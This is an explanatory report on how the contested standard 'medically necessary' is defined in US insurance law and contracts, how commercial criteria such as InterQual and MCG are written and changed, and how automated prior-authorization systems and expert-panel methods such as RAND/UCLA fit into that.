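# Encoding contested standards such as "medically necessary" in automated decision systems

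## What medical necessity means and why it is hard to specify

Medical necessity is a condition, set by an insurance contract or law, that care must meet before a payer will cover it. The payer may be a private insurer, an employer's health plan or a public programme. In the United States, the main public programmes are Medicare, which mostly serves people aged 65 and over, and Medicaid, which the federal government and the states run jointly for people on low incomes. American insurers have used the phrase in their contracts for decades, and physicians, patients, insurers and courts have long disagreed over which care qualifies.

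Health insurers now use software to help decide whether to approve care. In a National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) survey of health insurers in 16 states, 84% reported using AI or machine learning, though many of those uses are unrelated to approving care. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) notes that 37% used AI for prior authorization, which is approval before care is given. Developers must give such a system a specification: the rule, objective, training label or instruction that tells it what to aim at. "Medically necessary" is hard to specify because the phrase has several meanings, most of them imprecise, and the parties who use it want different things from it.

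### How a request becomes an approval or a denial

Payers apply the medical necessity standard most visibly in prior authorization, which requires a clinician to get approval before giving certain kinds of care. NAIC's *Prior Authorization White Paper* (2025) divides the process into four steps. First, the clinician sends the payer a request describing the proposed treatment. Second, the payer confirms that the patient has coverage and that the treatment needs authorization. Third, the payer compares the request with its criteria set, the written tests it uses to decide whether care is medically necessary. (Some payers write these tests themselves; others license commercial criteria, chiefly InterQual and MCG.) Fourth, software or a human reviewer approves the request, or a human reviewer approves part of it or denies it. A patient or clinician who disagrees can appeal, first to the payer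 and then, under private coverage, to an independent external reviewer.

MACPAC's *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), a report by the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, distinguishes administrative denials from those based on medical necessity criteria. Payers issue administrative denials because the plan does not cover the service, the provider is out of network or the request is incomplete. Approving less than the clinician asked for counts as a partial denial, so a payer that grants ten days of a thirty-day request has made an adverse decision.

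Hughes reported in *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows* (2026) that insurers' denial rates in 2025 ranged from 2% to 25%. Disagreement about necessity may not explain the whole range, since insurers may also differ in their members and in the services they choose to review. But NAIC found that insurers do define medical necessity differently for the same service, and that some publish a definition without the clinical criteria a physician would need to predict the insurer's decision.

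Federal rules now give Medicaid managed care plans seven days to make a standard prior authorization decision, down from fourteen, and require payers to open electronic connections for prior authorization by January 1, 2027. Few payers were ready six weeks before that deadline, according to Heath (2026), in *Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline*.

### Three questions in one word

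"Necessary" runs together three questions that have different answers and different people qualified to answer them.

- Is the care clinically appropriate? Appropriateness, in the sense that the research organisation RAND made standard, is a judgement that the expected benefit of care exceeds its expected harm by enough to make it worth doing, leaving cost aside.
- Does the contract or the law cover it?
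- Is it worth its cost?

Care can be clinically appropriate without being covered. A hearing aid may be exactly what a patient with hearing loss should have, but section 1862 of the Social Security Act (Social Security Administration, *Exclusions from Coverage and Medicare as Secondary Payer*) bars Medicare from paying for one, whatever the patient's clinical condition. In the late 1990s, a Stanford team drafted model contract language that deliberately allowed care to be "medically indicated" and still fall outside the benefits or fail the contract's test of necessity. The Institute of Medicine's *Essential Health Benefits* (2012) reprints that language alongside competing definitions.

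Cost is the factor most often left unstated. Insurers consider whether a service is the most cost-effective way to treat the patient, according to NAIC, but clinicians' standards may leave cost out. An insurer can therefore reject a service that a physician has called "medically necessary" without any clinical disagreement between them.

### What the law and the contracts say

Medicare's clause allows payment, with some listed exceptions, only for items or services that are "reasonable and necessary" to diagnose or treat an illness or injury, or to help a malformed part of the body work better. It defines neither "reasonable" nor "necessary" and does not mention cost. Medicare's contractors supply more detailed criteria. PDAC's *Reasonable and Necessary* lists accepted standards of practice, a suitable setting and qualified staff, and adds that the service must be one that "meets, but does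 not exceed, the patient's medical need". This last test is circular because it explains "necessary" in terms of need.

Private contracts are longer. Cigna Healthcare's *Medical Necessity Definitions* is typical: it covers services "that a physician, exercising prudent clinical judgment, would provide to a patient", provided that they pass five tests. The service must

1. serve to evaluate, diagnose or treat an illness, injury, disease or its symptoms;
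2. accord with "generally accepted standards of medical practice";
3. be "clinically appropriate, in terms of type, frequency, extent, site, and duration", and be regarded as effective for the patient's condition;
4. not be mainly for the convenience of the patient or the provider;
5. be "not more costly than an alternative service or sequence of services" that is at least as likely to give equivalent results.

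The first four tests concern medicine and motive. The fifth compares prices, but only between options that are equally good for the patient. Cigna Healthcare publishes four versions of the definition, and the last, for seniors treated by providers other than physicians, omits the fifth test. A programmer told to implement "Cigna's definition" would therefore need to know which version to use.

According to the National Academies' *Medical Necessity and Use of Evidence*, Aetna, CIGNA, Anthem/WellPoint, Humana and other insurers accepted nearly the same wording in settlements with medical societies and about 900,000 physicians. The American Medical Association has its own version, which the American Psychiatric Association endorses. It closely matches the settlement text on accepted standards and clinical appropriateness, but in place of the settlement's price comparison, it excludes care that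 is "primarily for the economic benefit of the health plans and purchasers".

Definitions vary further under Medicaid, because the federal statute leaves them to each state. Among the examples the Institute of Medicine collected, Tennessee required the least costly course for which adequate scientific evidence existed. New York's definition had no price test but required a condition serious enough, for instance, to endanger life, cause acute suffering or interfere with normal activity. The Stanford model contract required care to be cost-effective but specified that this need not mean the lowest price. In California, the lack of a clear, standard definition led to disputes between treating physicians and plans, according to a summary of the Stanford research by CHBRP, the programme that analyses health insurance bills for the state's legislature.

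### Ambiguity, vagueness and two kinds of disagreement

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes ambiguous terms from vague ones. An ambiguous term has several discrete meanings. For example, "harmful" may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. A vague term has one meaning with an uncertain boundary, such as "tall", which doesn't begin at any particular height. "Medically necessary" is both ambiguous and vague. It can mean clinically worth doing, owed under the contract, or the cheapest adequate option. Even if it is defined as clinically worth doing, it remains vague, because no specific number of days marks the point at which a hospital stay becomes too long.

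Someone with the authority to do so must choose which meaning of an ambiguous term applies. A vague term instead needs a cutoff, or a way of handling borderline cases.

Insurers have mostly responded by writing more specific rules. *Rules of Medical Necessity* (Monahan and Schwarcz, 2022) describes this as a shift from standards to rules, like replacing "drive at a reasonable speed" with a limit of 70 miles per hour. Courts had often found the broad clauses ambiguous (a legal term that can include what Gur-Arieh and colleagues call vague) and interpreted them against the insurer that wrote them. Insurers then moved the detail into long medical policies, such as one limiting proton beam therapy to patients with particular tumours who had already had a biopsy or partial removal. At Independence Blue Cross, the general definition applies only where no such policy exists. Rules are more predictable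 and far easier to program, but Monahan and Schwarcz point out that they wrongly include some cases and wrongly exclude others. Detailed rules can also be hard to apply. The *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025), a collection of legal and medical texts for training and testing software, starts from the observation that even experts struggle to apply coverage rules to particular situations.

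People who agree on what "medically necessary" means can still disagree about facts or values. Both kinds of disagreement arose over high-dose chemotherapy with a bone marrow transplant for breast cancer. Insurers refused to pay for it, calling it experimental, and courts rejected the refusal in several prominent cases. Later research settled the factual question by finding that the treatment gave no better outcomes than established, less expensive ones. Who should have paid before that was known remained a question of values, because the answer depends on how one weighs a dying patient's chance against the premiums of everyone else in the plan.

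The Stanford contract required scientific evidence of effectiveness for new treatments but let existing ones qualify through consistent professional standards or, failing those, convincing expert opinion. Better trials would not settle whether the burden of proof should fall on new treatments.

### The kinds of system in use

Hand-written rules are the oldest kind of automation and still the most common. Medicare's administrators describe an algorithm as a flow chart of if-then statements: if the patient has a certain diagnosis, the patient should be able to have the test. Every state and plan that MACPAC interviewed used some automation, most often rules like these that apply clinical criteria. Those that let software decide requests said that it either approves a request or refers it to a clinician, and that people make all denials on medical grounds. These accounts come from the states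 and plans themselves, and MACPAC also found that governments know little about how plans use these tools.

A predictive model forecasts an outcome from patterns in past records, without a written definition of medical necessity. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes insurers applying such models to historical claims to predict coverage decisions. The standard for necessity then becomes whatever earlier decisions had in common. If those decisions were too strict, the model learns to be too strict, because, as Mello and colleagues warn, it treats past denials as accurate signals of whether care was appropriate.

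Language models read and write ordinary text, so they can work on the clinical notes and policy manuals that other software cannot easily use. State Medicaid agencies use generative tools to turn free-text requests into structured data and to summarise reviewers' notes. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) tested how well three commercial models write clinicians' requests, using 45 physician-validated scenarios. Mean scores exceeded 97% and the evaluation detected no invented clinical facts, though the letters lacked administrative details that payers require. Writing a persuasive request is easier than judging one, because the writer already knows which conclusion to support.

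When a language model does have to judge, it can choose one of several legitimate readings of a term without the deliberation people would ordinarily go through. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this ambiguity collapse. They accept that a useful system must often pick a reading, but they worry that models do so at great scale and in confident prose, usually with no identifiable author or procedure that anyone could challenge.

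Medicare is testing AI for prior authorization of selected services in six states. Officials defend prior authorization as a way to reduce fraud and contain costs, while doctors and patients describe delays and errors in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026). These accounts don't show how much of the trouble comes from the software and how much from requiring approval.

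### A request for residential treatment

In a hypothetical case, an adult asks for residential addiction treatment, in which patients live at the facility. The patient is past withdrawal, has depression, has relapsed twice after outpatient care and lives with someone who uses drugs. The plan covers residential treatment when it is medically necessary. The payer's reviewer proposes an outpatient programme that is more intensive than the patient's earlier care and would cost less than residential treatment. The patient's clinician and the reviewer agree on all of these facts.

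| What both accept | What they can still dispute | Source of the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal is over | Whether "treatment" means managing the acute episode or also preventing the next relapse | Ambiguity |
| The patient has depression | Whether it is severe enough to call for staff on site day and night | Vagueness |
| Two relapses followed outpatient care | Whether more intensive outpatient care would work as well as residential care | Fact, in the form of a forecast |
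| Someone at home uses drugs | Whether an unsafe home is a medical reason or a housing problem | Ambiguity |
| Residential care costs more | How much better the chance of recovery must be to justify the difference | Values |

The contract decides which of these disputes matters most. Cigna Healthcare's usual wording lets the payer refuse if the cheaper programme is at least as likely to give equivalent results, so the forecast is very important. The two relapses are evidence against equivalence but do not refute it, because the patient has not yet tried the more intensive version. A plan document from Surest (2026) expressly includes the "service site" in the price comparison, so a bed in a facility is compared directly with treatment from home. It leaves the finding to the claims administrator. The behavioural-health definition used by Health Net, a Californian plan, does not include a price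 comparison and excludes services that are primarily for the plan's economic benefit. A reviewer using that definition could refuse only on clinical grounds.

Any program that decides this request has a position built into it on every dispute that affects the outcome, even if nobody who built it noticed the dispute. Whose specification does the program contain, and how would anyone notice if its answers departed from professional consensus? Professional consensus here means what qualified practitioners agree on, as shown by a stated procedure such as a rating panel or a specialty society's guideline.

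## Finding out who sets the criterion

The choice that leads to a denial can come from any of seven layers: statute or regulation, contract, adopted guideline, commercial criteria, the plan's own modifications, software settings and human reviewer. The denial letter usually names the doctor who signed it and the criteria set the payer used, but the choice may have been made at another layer. Different people control each layer, so a complaint about the wrong one will probably fail.

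### Tracing a denial to its author

The trace runs from the law downwards, because a higher layer can overrule the ones beneath it.

1. Statute or regulation. Find out what kind of coverage the patient has, since that determines which law applies. State insurance law governs a policy that an insurer sells. Federal law largely exempts an employer that pays claims from its own funds (a self-insured plan) from state rules about benefits, even if the employer hires the same insurer to process the claims.
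2. Contract. Get the full plan document, not the summary, and read the definition of medical necessity and the exclusions.
3. Adopted guideline. Ask which outside guidelines or criteria the payer's medical policy team has adopted for this service, and when.
4. Commercial criteria. Note the product, the edition and the subset, which is InterQual's name for the criteria covering one condition or service. In Optum's *Simplifying Medicare compliance*, a webinar by the company that sells InterQual, a consultant said that plans typically cite the version and subset in the denial letter. Dates matter too. According to Highmark's *Latest Edition of MCG Care Guidelines*, the insurer applies the 29th edition to care that starts before July 27, 2026, even though the 30th is available from that day.
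5. The plan's own modifications. Compare the text the payer applied with the vendor's unmodified text of the same edition.
6. Software settings. Ask how the system selected this criteria set for this request, and whether an automated step marked any criterion as unmet.
7. Human reviewer. Find out who reviewed the request, who employs them and whether they could depart from the criteria. Payers often hire outside firms for this. NMR, one such firm, states in its policy that a client can delegate the authority to perform a function but not the responsibility for its being done properly.

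Patients in private employer plans have a legal right to much of this material. Federal claims rules entitle them to a free copy of any internal rule or guideline that the plan relied on to deny a claim. Federal parity law, which stops plans from restricting mental health and addiction care more tightly than other care, also entitles them to the plan's medical necessity criteria for those conditions. It is less clear whether either right covers the software settings.

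Investigators can identify who set the criterion by asking whether a denied request would have succeeded if one layer had been different and the rest had stayed the same. If so, whoever controls that layer helped cause the denial. This can be true of more than one layer.

### The residential case, layer by layer

In the earlier example, an adult asks for residential addiction treatment, but the payer's reviewer would send them to an intensive outpatient programme. Suppose the payer licenses a commercial criteria set under which an unsafe home justifies residential care, and its medical policy team has added the condition that the patient must already have tried intensive outpatient treatment. The alternative to the commercial set is the ASAM Criteria, published by a professional society, the American Society of Addiction Medicine.

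| Layer | What happens in this case | Who could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Statute or regulation | A Californian insurer would have to use the ASAM Criteria; a self-insured employer in the same city would not | Legislators, and regulators who enforce the law |
| Contract | The definition may or may not let the payer compare prices | The insurer, or the employer at renewal |
| Adopted guideline | The payer chose the commercial set over the ASAM Criteria | The medical policy team |
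| Commercial criteria | The unsafe home qualifies the patient | The vendor's clinical editors, in a later edition |
| The plan's own modifications | The patient has not tried intensive outpatient treatment, so the request fails | The medical policy team |
| Software settings | The system loads the modified criteria and marks the added condition "not met" | The staff who configure it |
| Human reviewer | The reviewer agrees and signs | The reviewer, a medical director, or an external reviewer on appeal |

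The medical policy team is mainly responsible for this denial. If it removed its condition, the patient would qualify under the commercial criteria, unless the contract's price comparison still prevented that. The reviewer is also responsible if the payer's procedures allowed an exception. The vendor is not responsible, although the letter may name only the vendor and the doctor.

Replacing the commercial set with the ASAM Criteria would not guarantee a bed. NAIC's *Mental Health Parity and Addiction Equity Act (MHPAEA) (B) Working Group* (2024) records Maureen Boyle of ASAM explaining the criteria to state insurance regulators in August 2024. The criteria include the patient's recovery environment, so the drug use at home counts. But they recommend the least intensive level of care at which the patient can be treated safely and effectively. ASAM's levels also include recovery residences,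 which offer housing, and a reviewer could propose one with intensive outpatient treatment. Whether the plan would pay for the housing depends on the contract.

A regulator at the meeting also asked what happens if there is no suitable programme nearby, and the answers differed. MCG's representative said that under its guidelines the patient would move to the next level of care. InterQual's said the health plan would decide. Boyle said that ASAM allows a request to move up a level. Michael Flaum, who presented LOCUS, a level-of-care tool from the American Association for Community Psychiatry, said that under LOCUS the plan would be expected to fund the higher level.

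### How InterQual and MCG are written and who owns them

InterQual dates from 1976 and has changed hands several times. *Determining appropriateness for rehabilitation or other subacute care* (Poulos and Eagar, 2007) listed it as a product of McKesson, a healthcare company. It later belonged to Change Healthcare, which Optum agreed in January 2021 to buy for $7.84 billion in cash plus about $5 billion in debt. Optum is part of UnitedHealth Group, so one of the two leading commercial criteria sets now belongs to the parent of UnitedHealthcare, a very large insurer. The other, MCG, was formerly called Milliman Care Guidelines, as Craft's *MCG Health* notes. It began in 1988 inside an actuarial firm, and the media company Hearst bought it in 2012.

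Optum's *5 step InterQual evidence-based development process* lists the steps as research, critical appraisal of studies, drafting, peer review, and a final quality check before release. According to Coughlin's *We follow the science — and defend against bias*, around 50 clinicians appraise the evidence. Outside reviewers, two-thirds of them physicians, then check the content in their own specialties. Optum screens these reviewers for conflicts of interest and renews their credentials every two years. The reviewer panel has since grown to more than 1,200 people, according to Optum's *InterQual Criteria*.

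MCG Health described a similar process in its presentation to regulators. Its editors search the literature each year, review what they find for quality and relevance, and grade it. Randomised trials and systematic reviews get the top grade, and observational studies get the second. The third grade covers unpublished material, including analyses of large databases, written protocols from large medical practices and reports from expert practitioners. An "evidence-based" criterion may therefore rest on a trial or on what some practices already do, and a payer has to look up the grade of the evidence to know which. A board-certified psychiatrist writes the behavioural health guidelines, and practising clinicians from outside the company review them.

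Neither company explains in these accounts what happens when an outside reviewer disagrees with the editors. When Poulos and Eagar looked for independent evidence on such tools, they found little in peer-reviewed journals, and access to the tools was restricted because they were proprietary. InterQual had the most coverage, with about 25 papers or citations.

Payers and hospitals both license the criteria. A majority of US health plans and more than 3,200 hospitals use MCG, according to MCG Health's *30th Edition of MCG Care Guidelines Reflects Advances in Evidence-Based Medicine* (2026). *InterQual Overview for National Association of Insurance Commissioners* (Johnson and Finn, 2024) lists more than 4,300 hospitals and more than 300 payers and government bodies as InterQual customers. MCG charges by subscription and stresses that its income does not depend on whether payers approve claims.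 By contrast, in WISeR, Medicare's six-state trial of AI in prior authorization, contractors' pay is tied to the spending they avert. MCG publishes a numbered edition each year, while InterQual updates its content one to four times a year.

### What payers do with the criteria they license

Both companies let payers change the text, but neither treats the altered version as its own. At the 2024 meeting, MCG's representative told regulators that a payer that customises the guidelines cannot claim to be applying MCG's. InterQual's representative said that altered content becomes "custom content" and that users implement the criteria very differently from one another.

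Priority Health, a Michigan insurer, titled a notice *We'll use 2026 InterQual criteria starting July 13*, but the notice lists 14 types of authorization, from hospital admission to substance use disorders, for which decisions will rest on "modifications to 2026 InterQual criteria". Two of them, the criteria for adult and for child hospital admissions, have an asterisk and a note about "several criteria set revisions based on best practices and available evidence". A physician cannot tell from this whether Priority Health changed all 14 sets or only those two, or whether the changes made approval harder or easier. Someone denied residential treatment under the substance use criteria would have to request the text that Priority Health applied.

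The software's settings also affect which criteria apply. In the webinar, Optum's staff explained that InterQual can display different criteria depending on the member's line of business (a commercial plan or Medicare, for instance) and can select a subset based on the date and location of service. A payer can rank the available policies, edit InterQual's criteria or write its own. A mistake in these settings could apply the wrong test to every member of a plan, even if the criteria themselves hadn't changed. Optum also sells a library of ready-made explanations for denial letters, so the vendor may have written the stated reason for a denial as well.

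Optum's Auth Accelerator uses AI to read the documents a provider submits, match them to the applicable criteria and recommend answers to a reviewer. MCG offers a comparable product, which it estimates cuts the time for a necessity review by 70–80%. Optum says that clinicians remain in charge and that its product is not meant to automate denials, though its product director said he could imagine some plans later removing the human in certain scenarios. The software records whether a reviewer looked at the evidence behind a recommendation or simply accepted it. Anyone tracing a denial could use that log to judge whether the reviewer made the decision, and it would be better evidence than a signature. In a letter to UnitedHealthcare, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2025) cited concerns that people handling prior authorization may have been pressured to follow machine-generated recommendations.

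### How far three large insurers differ

Payers also decide which services to check. In a research letter in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Zaari Jabri and colleagues compared the rules in the public provider manuals of Aetna, Humana and UnitedHealthcare. The manuals often run to hundreds of pages. The team used ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo to extract the billing codes that needed prior authorization and each insurer's approval requirements. AJMC's *Commercial Insurer Prior Authorization Rules Remain Highly Fragmented* (2026) reports the results.

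| Who required prior authorization | Billing codes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three insurers | 638 | 14% |
| Two of the three | 949 | 20% |
| Only one | 3,058 | 66% |
| Total | 4,645 | 100% |

Requirements for approval also differed. Aetna asked for a review of where the care would take place (the "site of service") for more than 200 services. UnitedHealthcare did so for 33 and Humana for 11.

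Clinical reasons seem unlikely to explain so little overlap, since the three companies insure broadly similar people and can read the same research. However, the study compared only which services trigger a check and what kind of check follows, not how sick a patient must be to pass. It tested the extraction by comparing the number of codes found with the number of services in each manual, but a requirement could have been misread even where the counts matched. It also left out the outside firms that handle some reviews. The results do show that two payers could license identical criteria and still treat the same patient differently, because only one of them requires a check for the service.

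### The dispute over Milliman and Robertson's guidelines

People disputed commercial criteria long before AI was involved. In the 1990s Milliman and Robertson, the actuarial firm where MCG began, published guidelines that set target lengths for hospital stays. The target for an uncomplicated vaginal birth was about one day, while professional societies of obstetricians and paediatricians recommended 48 hours, and 96 after a caesarean. As insurers shortened the stays they covered, critics began to speak of "drive-through deliveries".

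Congress responded with the Newborns' and Mothers' Health Protection Act of 1996. A plan that covers hospital stays for childbirth may not limit them to less than 48 hours after a vaginal birth or 96 hours after a caesarean, and may not require the provider to get authorization for a stay of that length. The mother can still leave earlier if she and her clinician agree. Congress adopted the professional societies' numbers without having to establish that every woman needs two days in hospital, and it moved the decision about early discharge from the payer to the mother and her clinician.

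The argument over children was harder to settle. In a 2000 study in *Pediatrics*, Marion Sills and colleagues compared the firm's targets for children's hospital stays with actual stays and found that children commonly stayed longer. The long stays may mean that the guidelines were unrealistic, as the firm's critics could argue, but they may also reflect habit, slow tests or a lack of care at home. In the research on hospital use that Poulos and Eagar reviewed, between 19% and 60% of days in acute care failed the review criteria. They cautioned that it is only an assumption that such patients would do better in a less intensive setting. Researchers can't tell whether the targets or the practice is wrong just by comparing them. They would also need to know what happened to the children who went home sooner.

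The study is relevant to how a payer may use such a number. A target describes what is achievable for an uncomplicated patient when everything goes well, so a hospital can use it to look for avoidable delays. If a payer treats it as the longest stay it will cover, ordinary patients will exceed the limit, and the payer will have created a new criterion without editing the guideline. MCG's representative told regulators in 2024 that the guidelines are not algorithms that decide what a user should do. A programmer who turns the target into a cutoff makes the guidelines function as such an algorithm.

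### Laws that decide whose criteria count

The 1996 law set two numbers for one service. Legislators cannot do that for all of medicine, so more recent laws specify where criteria may come from.

Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that Medicare pays to cover its members. In a 2023 rule, CMS's *Medicare Program; Contract Year 2024 Policy and Technical Changes* (2023), the agency that runs Medicare restricted the criteria these plans may add. Under 42 CFR 422.101(b)(6), a plan may create internal coverage criteria only when Medicare's own criteria are not fully established. This covers three situations:

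- the plan needs additional criteria to interpret or supplement general provisions, so that it can decide necessity consistently;
- a national or local Medicare coverage policy explicitly allows coverage beyond the uses it lists;
- no Medicare statute, regulation or coverage policy sets criteria at all.

A plan's internal criteria must be based on current evidence in widely used treatment guidelines or clinical literature. The plan must publish the criteria with a summary of the evidence, a list of sources and its rationale for adopting them. When the criteria supplement a general provision, the plan must also show that their clinical benefits are highly likely to outweigh any harms, including harm from delayed or reduced access to care.

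The rule is less strict than AHA's *CMS Finalizes CY 2024 Medicare Advantage Rule* (2023) makes it sound. The bulletin, from the hospitals' trade association, summarised it as a ban on internal or proprietary criteria that traditional Medicare doesn't have. But "reasonable and necessary" is itself a general provision that someone has to interpret, so the first of the three situations can cover a great deal.

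Lawyers and vendors describe CMS's position on commercial criteria differently. The law firm King & Spalding wrote that CMS "took a dim view" of InterQual and MCG: plans may not use them to change criteria that Medicare has already set, or to make decisions with an algorithm that ignores the patient's circumstances. Optum's consultant told payers that CMS had cited InterQual as appropriate where no Medicare coverage policy exists. These accounts can both be right, but a plan that adopts InterQual must publish and justify it, and cannot use the vendor's copyright as a reason not to.

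CMS later proposed a definition of "internal coverage criteria". APTA (2025), the physical therapists' association, reported in January 2025 that the definition covered "any policies, measures, tools, or guidelines" that a plan relied on and Medicare's own rules did not expressly state, whether the plan or a third party had developed them. The word "tools" would have made it harder to argue that a scoring program is not a criterion. CMS also proposed to drop the test of benefits against harms because it was difficult to enforce. In April, APTA (2025) reported that CMS had deferred the definition after receiving more than 33,000 comments on the rule as a whole.

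California went further for mental health and addiction care. Since 2021, its SB 855 has required state-regulated plans to apply the latest criteria from the nonprofit professional association for the relevant clinical specialty. Plans may not add different or more restrictive criteria. They may use other criteria only for care outside the association's scope or for newer types of care its criteria do not yet cover. Plans must also train reviewers and test whether they reach the same answers, with a pass rate of at least 90%. The condition the policy team added in the residential case would violate this statute if it were stricter than the ASAM Criteria. The statute does not cover self-insured employer plans or Medicaid managed care.

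Other states have taken similar steps. Boyle told the regulators that 15 states require commercial payers to use the ASAM Criteria. Enforcement can lag behind legislation. Illinois already ties medical necessity to independent clinical standards, but The Kennedy Forum (2026), a mental health advocacy group, is still asking for regulations and active oversight to make insurers comply. NCOIL (2024), an organisation of state legislators who work on insurance, has drafted a model law for other states that would regulate any criteria an insurer uses to review care. That would include a modified version of InterQual, whatever the insurer called it.

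### The payers' case and the critics'

Payers have a good historical argument for written criteria. When utilisation review (checking whether care is appropriate) began, reviewers relied on their own judgement. Poulos and Eagar recount that reviewers agreed with one another too rarely, even when they were physicians chosen for their expertise, and that explicit criteria were introduced in response. Without them, a patient's coverage could depend on which doctor reviewed the case.

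The insurers' trade association also argues from waste and safety. AHIP's *Prior Authorization* (2025) says an estimated 25% of US health spending is unnecessary. As an example, it says a reviewer might redirect a patient with abdominal pain from a CT scan to an ultrasound, which costs less and involves no radiation. In AHIP's survey, commercial plans ultimately approved about 97% of requests for medical services. Every responding plan said it does not use AI to deny care on clinical grounds without a clinician's review. In a study for the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, cited by NAIC, the actuarial firm Milliman estimated that abolishing prior authorization would raise commercial premiums by $43–63 billion a year.

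These figures support having a review more than they support any particular criterion. The 25% includes fraud, poor coordination and outdated technology, much of which a necessity check cannot remove. The approval rates come from the plans themselves and leave out patients whose doctors never requested approval. Milliman was working for an insurers' association. Its estimate measures avoided spending, which would include spending on any appropriate care that payers refused.

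Critics object first to secrecy. According to UCLA Health's *Link to MCG Health*, its medical group uses MCG's guidelines to decide necessity but may not distribute them without MCG's permission. Patients can view the relevant guidelines online after accepting terms, filling in a form and completing a verification step, but they cannot print them. This is enough to read one criterion. Tracing who set it also requires comparing editions and checking a payer's changes, and this kind of access is poorly suited to both.

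The second objection is that the criteria are too strict. Mental Health Association of Maryland argued that commercial payers often use criteria more restrictive than generally accepted standards of care, and patients litigated this charge in *Wit v. United Behavioral Health*. In July 2024, four professional associations, including ASAM and the American Psychiatric Association, wrote to the US Department of Labor about proprietary criteria they considered faulty. According to The Kennedy Forum (2025), they objected that MCG could not ensure that its criteria matched their standards. MCG maintains that its guidelines align with those of ASAM and the American Psychiatric Association. These incompatible claims concern existing documents, so a clause-by-clause comparison should be able to settle much of the dispute.

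The influence of financial interest is harder to establish. Presenters for MCG, InterQual's main competitor, were told to point out that InterQual's new owner might influence it, which is both a fair concern and a sales pitch. Ownership by UnitedHealth Group creates a motive, but proving influence would require comparing InterQual editions from before and after the purchase to see whether criteria tightened without new evidence. MCG has no insurer as a parent, but it needs payers to renew their subscriptions. Its hospital customers create the opposite pressure, since they want criteria that their admissions can meet.

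Nonprofit authorship removes the payer's direct interest in a strict criterion, but it doesn't remove every conflict of interest. Members of a professional society earn their living from the care it describes, and generous criteria can bring them more patients. The society may also have its own revenue at stake. ASAM licenses its criteria to dozens of health plans, and Boyle's slides, presented alongside those of Johnson and Finn, also list training and a certification programme. MCG gives possible bias as its reason for citing specialty societies' guidelines only if it judges the evidence valid and free from conflicts of interest, but MCG has a potential conflict of its own because payers are its customers.

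There are still reasons to prefer the societies, at least for judging clinical appropriateness. ASAM's rule is to choose the least intensive level of care that is safe and effective, which works against its members' financial interest in longer, more expensive treatment. Its governing committees approved the final standards and its board approved the major changes, so there are identifiable people to hold responsible. Payers also treat the profession as the authority. AHIP defends prior authorization by arguing that some physicians depart from the standards "defined by their respective specialty societies". But these reasons don't qualify a society to decide how much a plan's members should pay in premiums for a slightly better chance of recovery.

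Commercial and nonprofit criteria are also becoming harder to separate. ASAM and InterQual developed software that turns ASAM's criteria into an interactive tool for reviewers. Optum's *InterQual 2026 marks 50 years of clinical rigor, advancing automated, evidence-based care* (2026) announced a similar arrangement for LOCUS. A California insurer can therefore comply with SB 855 by applying a professional society's criteria through software owned by a competitor's parent company. The statute determines who writes the criteria, but the insurer's staff still configure the software, so anyone tracing the criterion also has to check their settings.

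## Establishing what professionals agree on

Judging whether a criterion matches what practitioners would recommend requires an account of professional consensus from a source other than the payer or its vendor. Knowing who wrote the criterion is not enough. One respected physician's opinion is not enough either, since even expert reviewers often disagree, as the early years of utilisation review showed. Researchers have therefore developed formal procedures for collecting many clinicians' judgements and measuring how much they agree.

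RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed one of these, the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, in the mid-1980s. They wanted to know how often patients had procedures they did not need or missed ones they did. Trials alone could not tell them, because many procedures had no good trials, and a trial that finds an average benefit may offer little guidance about a patient who is older or sicker than its participants. The method therefore combines the available evidence with expert judgement about specific kinds of patient.

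### From evidence to a classification

*The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) describes the steps in enough detail to apply them to the earlier request for residential addiction treatment.

Staff begin by reviewing the research. They give most weight to randomised trials but accept weaker evidence, such as cohort studies and case series, where trials are lacking. Every panel member receives the same review. Writing a review from scratch takes at least six months of work.

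Meanwhile, clinicians and researchers write a list of patient scenarios, which the manual calls indications. Each combines the facts that doctors weigh when they decide. For heart surgery, these include the severity of the chest pain, which arteries are diseased and how well the heart pumps. A list for residential addiction treatment might use four variables:

- withdrawal risk (none, moderate or severe);
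- depression (none, mild or severe);
- earlier treatment (none, one relapse after outpatient care, or two or more);
- home (stable, or shared with someone who uses drugs).

These combine into 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 scenarios. Each patient should fit at most one scenario, and the same answer should suit every patient who fits it. The organisers also have to define terms such as "severe" depression before anyone rates the scenarios. The term is still vague in ordinary use, but readers can see where the organisers put the boundary.

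Lists of scenarios have ranged from about 200 for gallbladder removal to more than 3,000 for cataract surgery, and many of the scenarios describe patients doctors rarely or never see. In *Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery by three physician panels*, the panels scored 2,894 scenarios, but the researchers needed only 259 of them to classify 1,020 actual patients. Two panels could therefore agree on most of a list and still disagree about the patients doctors usually see.

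The organisers then choose seven to 15 panellists, often nine, from people nominated by specialty societies and others. They look for professional standing, no conflicts of interest, and a mix of regions and workplaces. Most panels include both specialists who perform the procedure and doctors who do not. An American heart panel, for example, had three heart surgeons, three cardiologists who perform invasive procedures, one cardiologist who does not, and two internists. Fitch and colleagues also advise against choosing people who are domineering or known for rigid views on the subject. This probably improves the meeting, but it could exclude a minority position that a fair account of the profession should include.

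Panellists first rate every scenario privately from 1 to 9. A 1 means the expected harms greatly outweigh the benefits, and a 9 means the reverse. A 5 means either that the two are about equal or that the panellist cannot judge. The instructions use the definition of appropriateness introduced earlier, which Robert Brook of RAND and his colleagues published in 1986. It requires the expected benefit to exceed the expected harm "by a sufficiently wide margin that the procedure is worth doing, exclusive of cost". Panellists imagine an average patient, physician and facility, so the lack of a good outpatient programme in one town should not affect their ratings.

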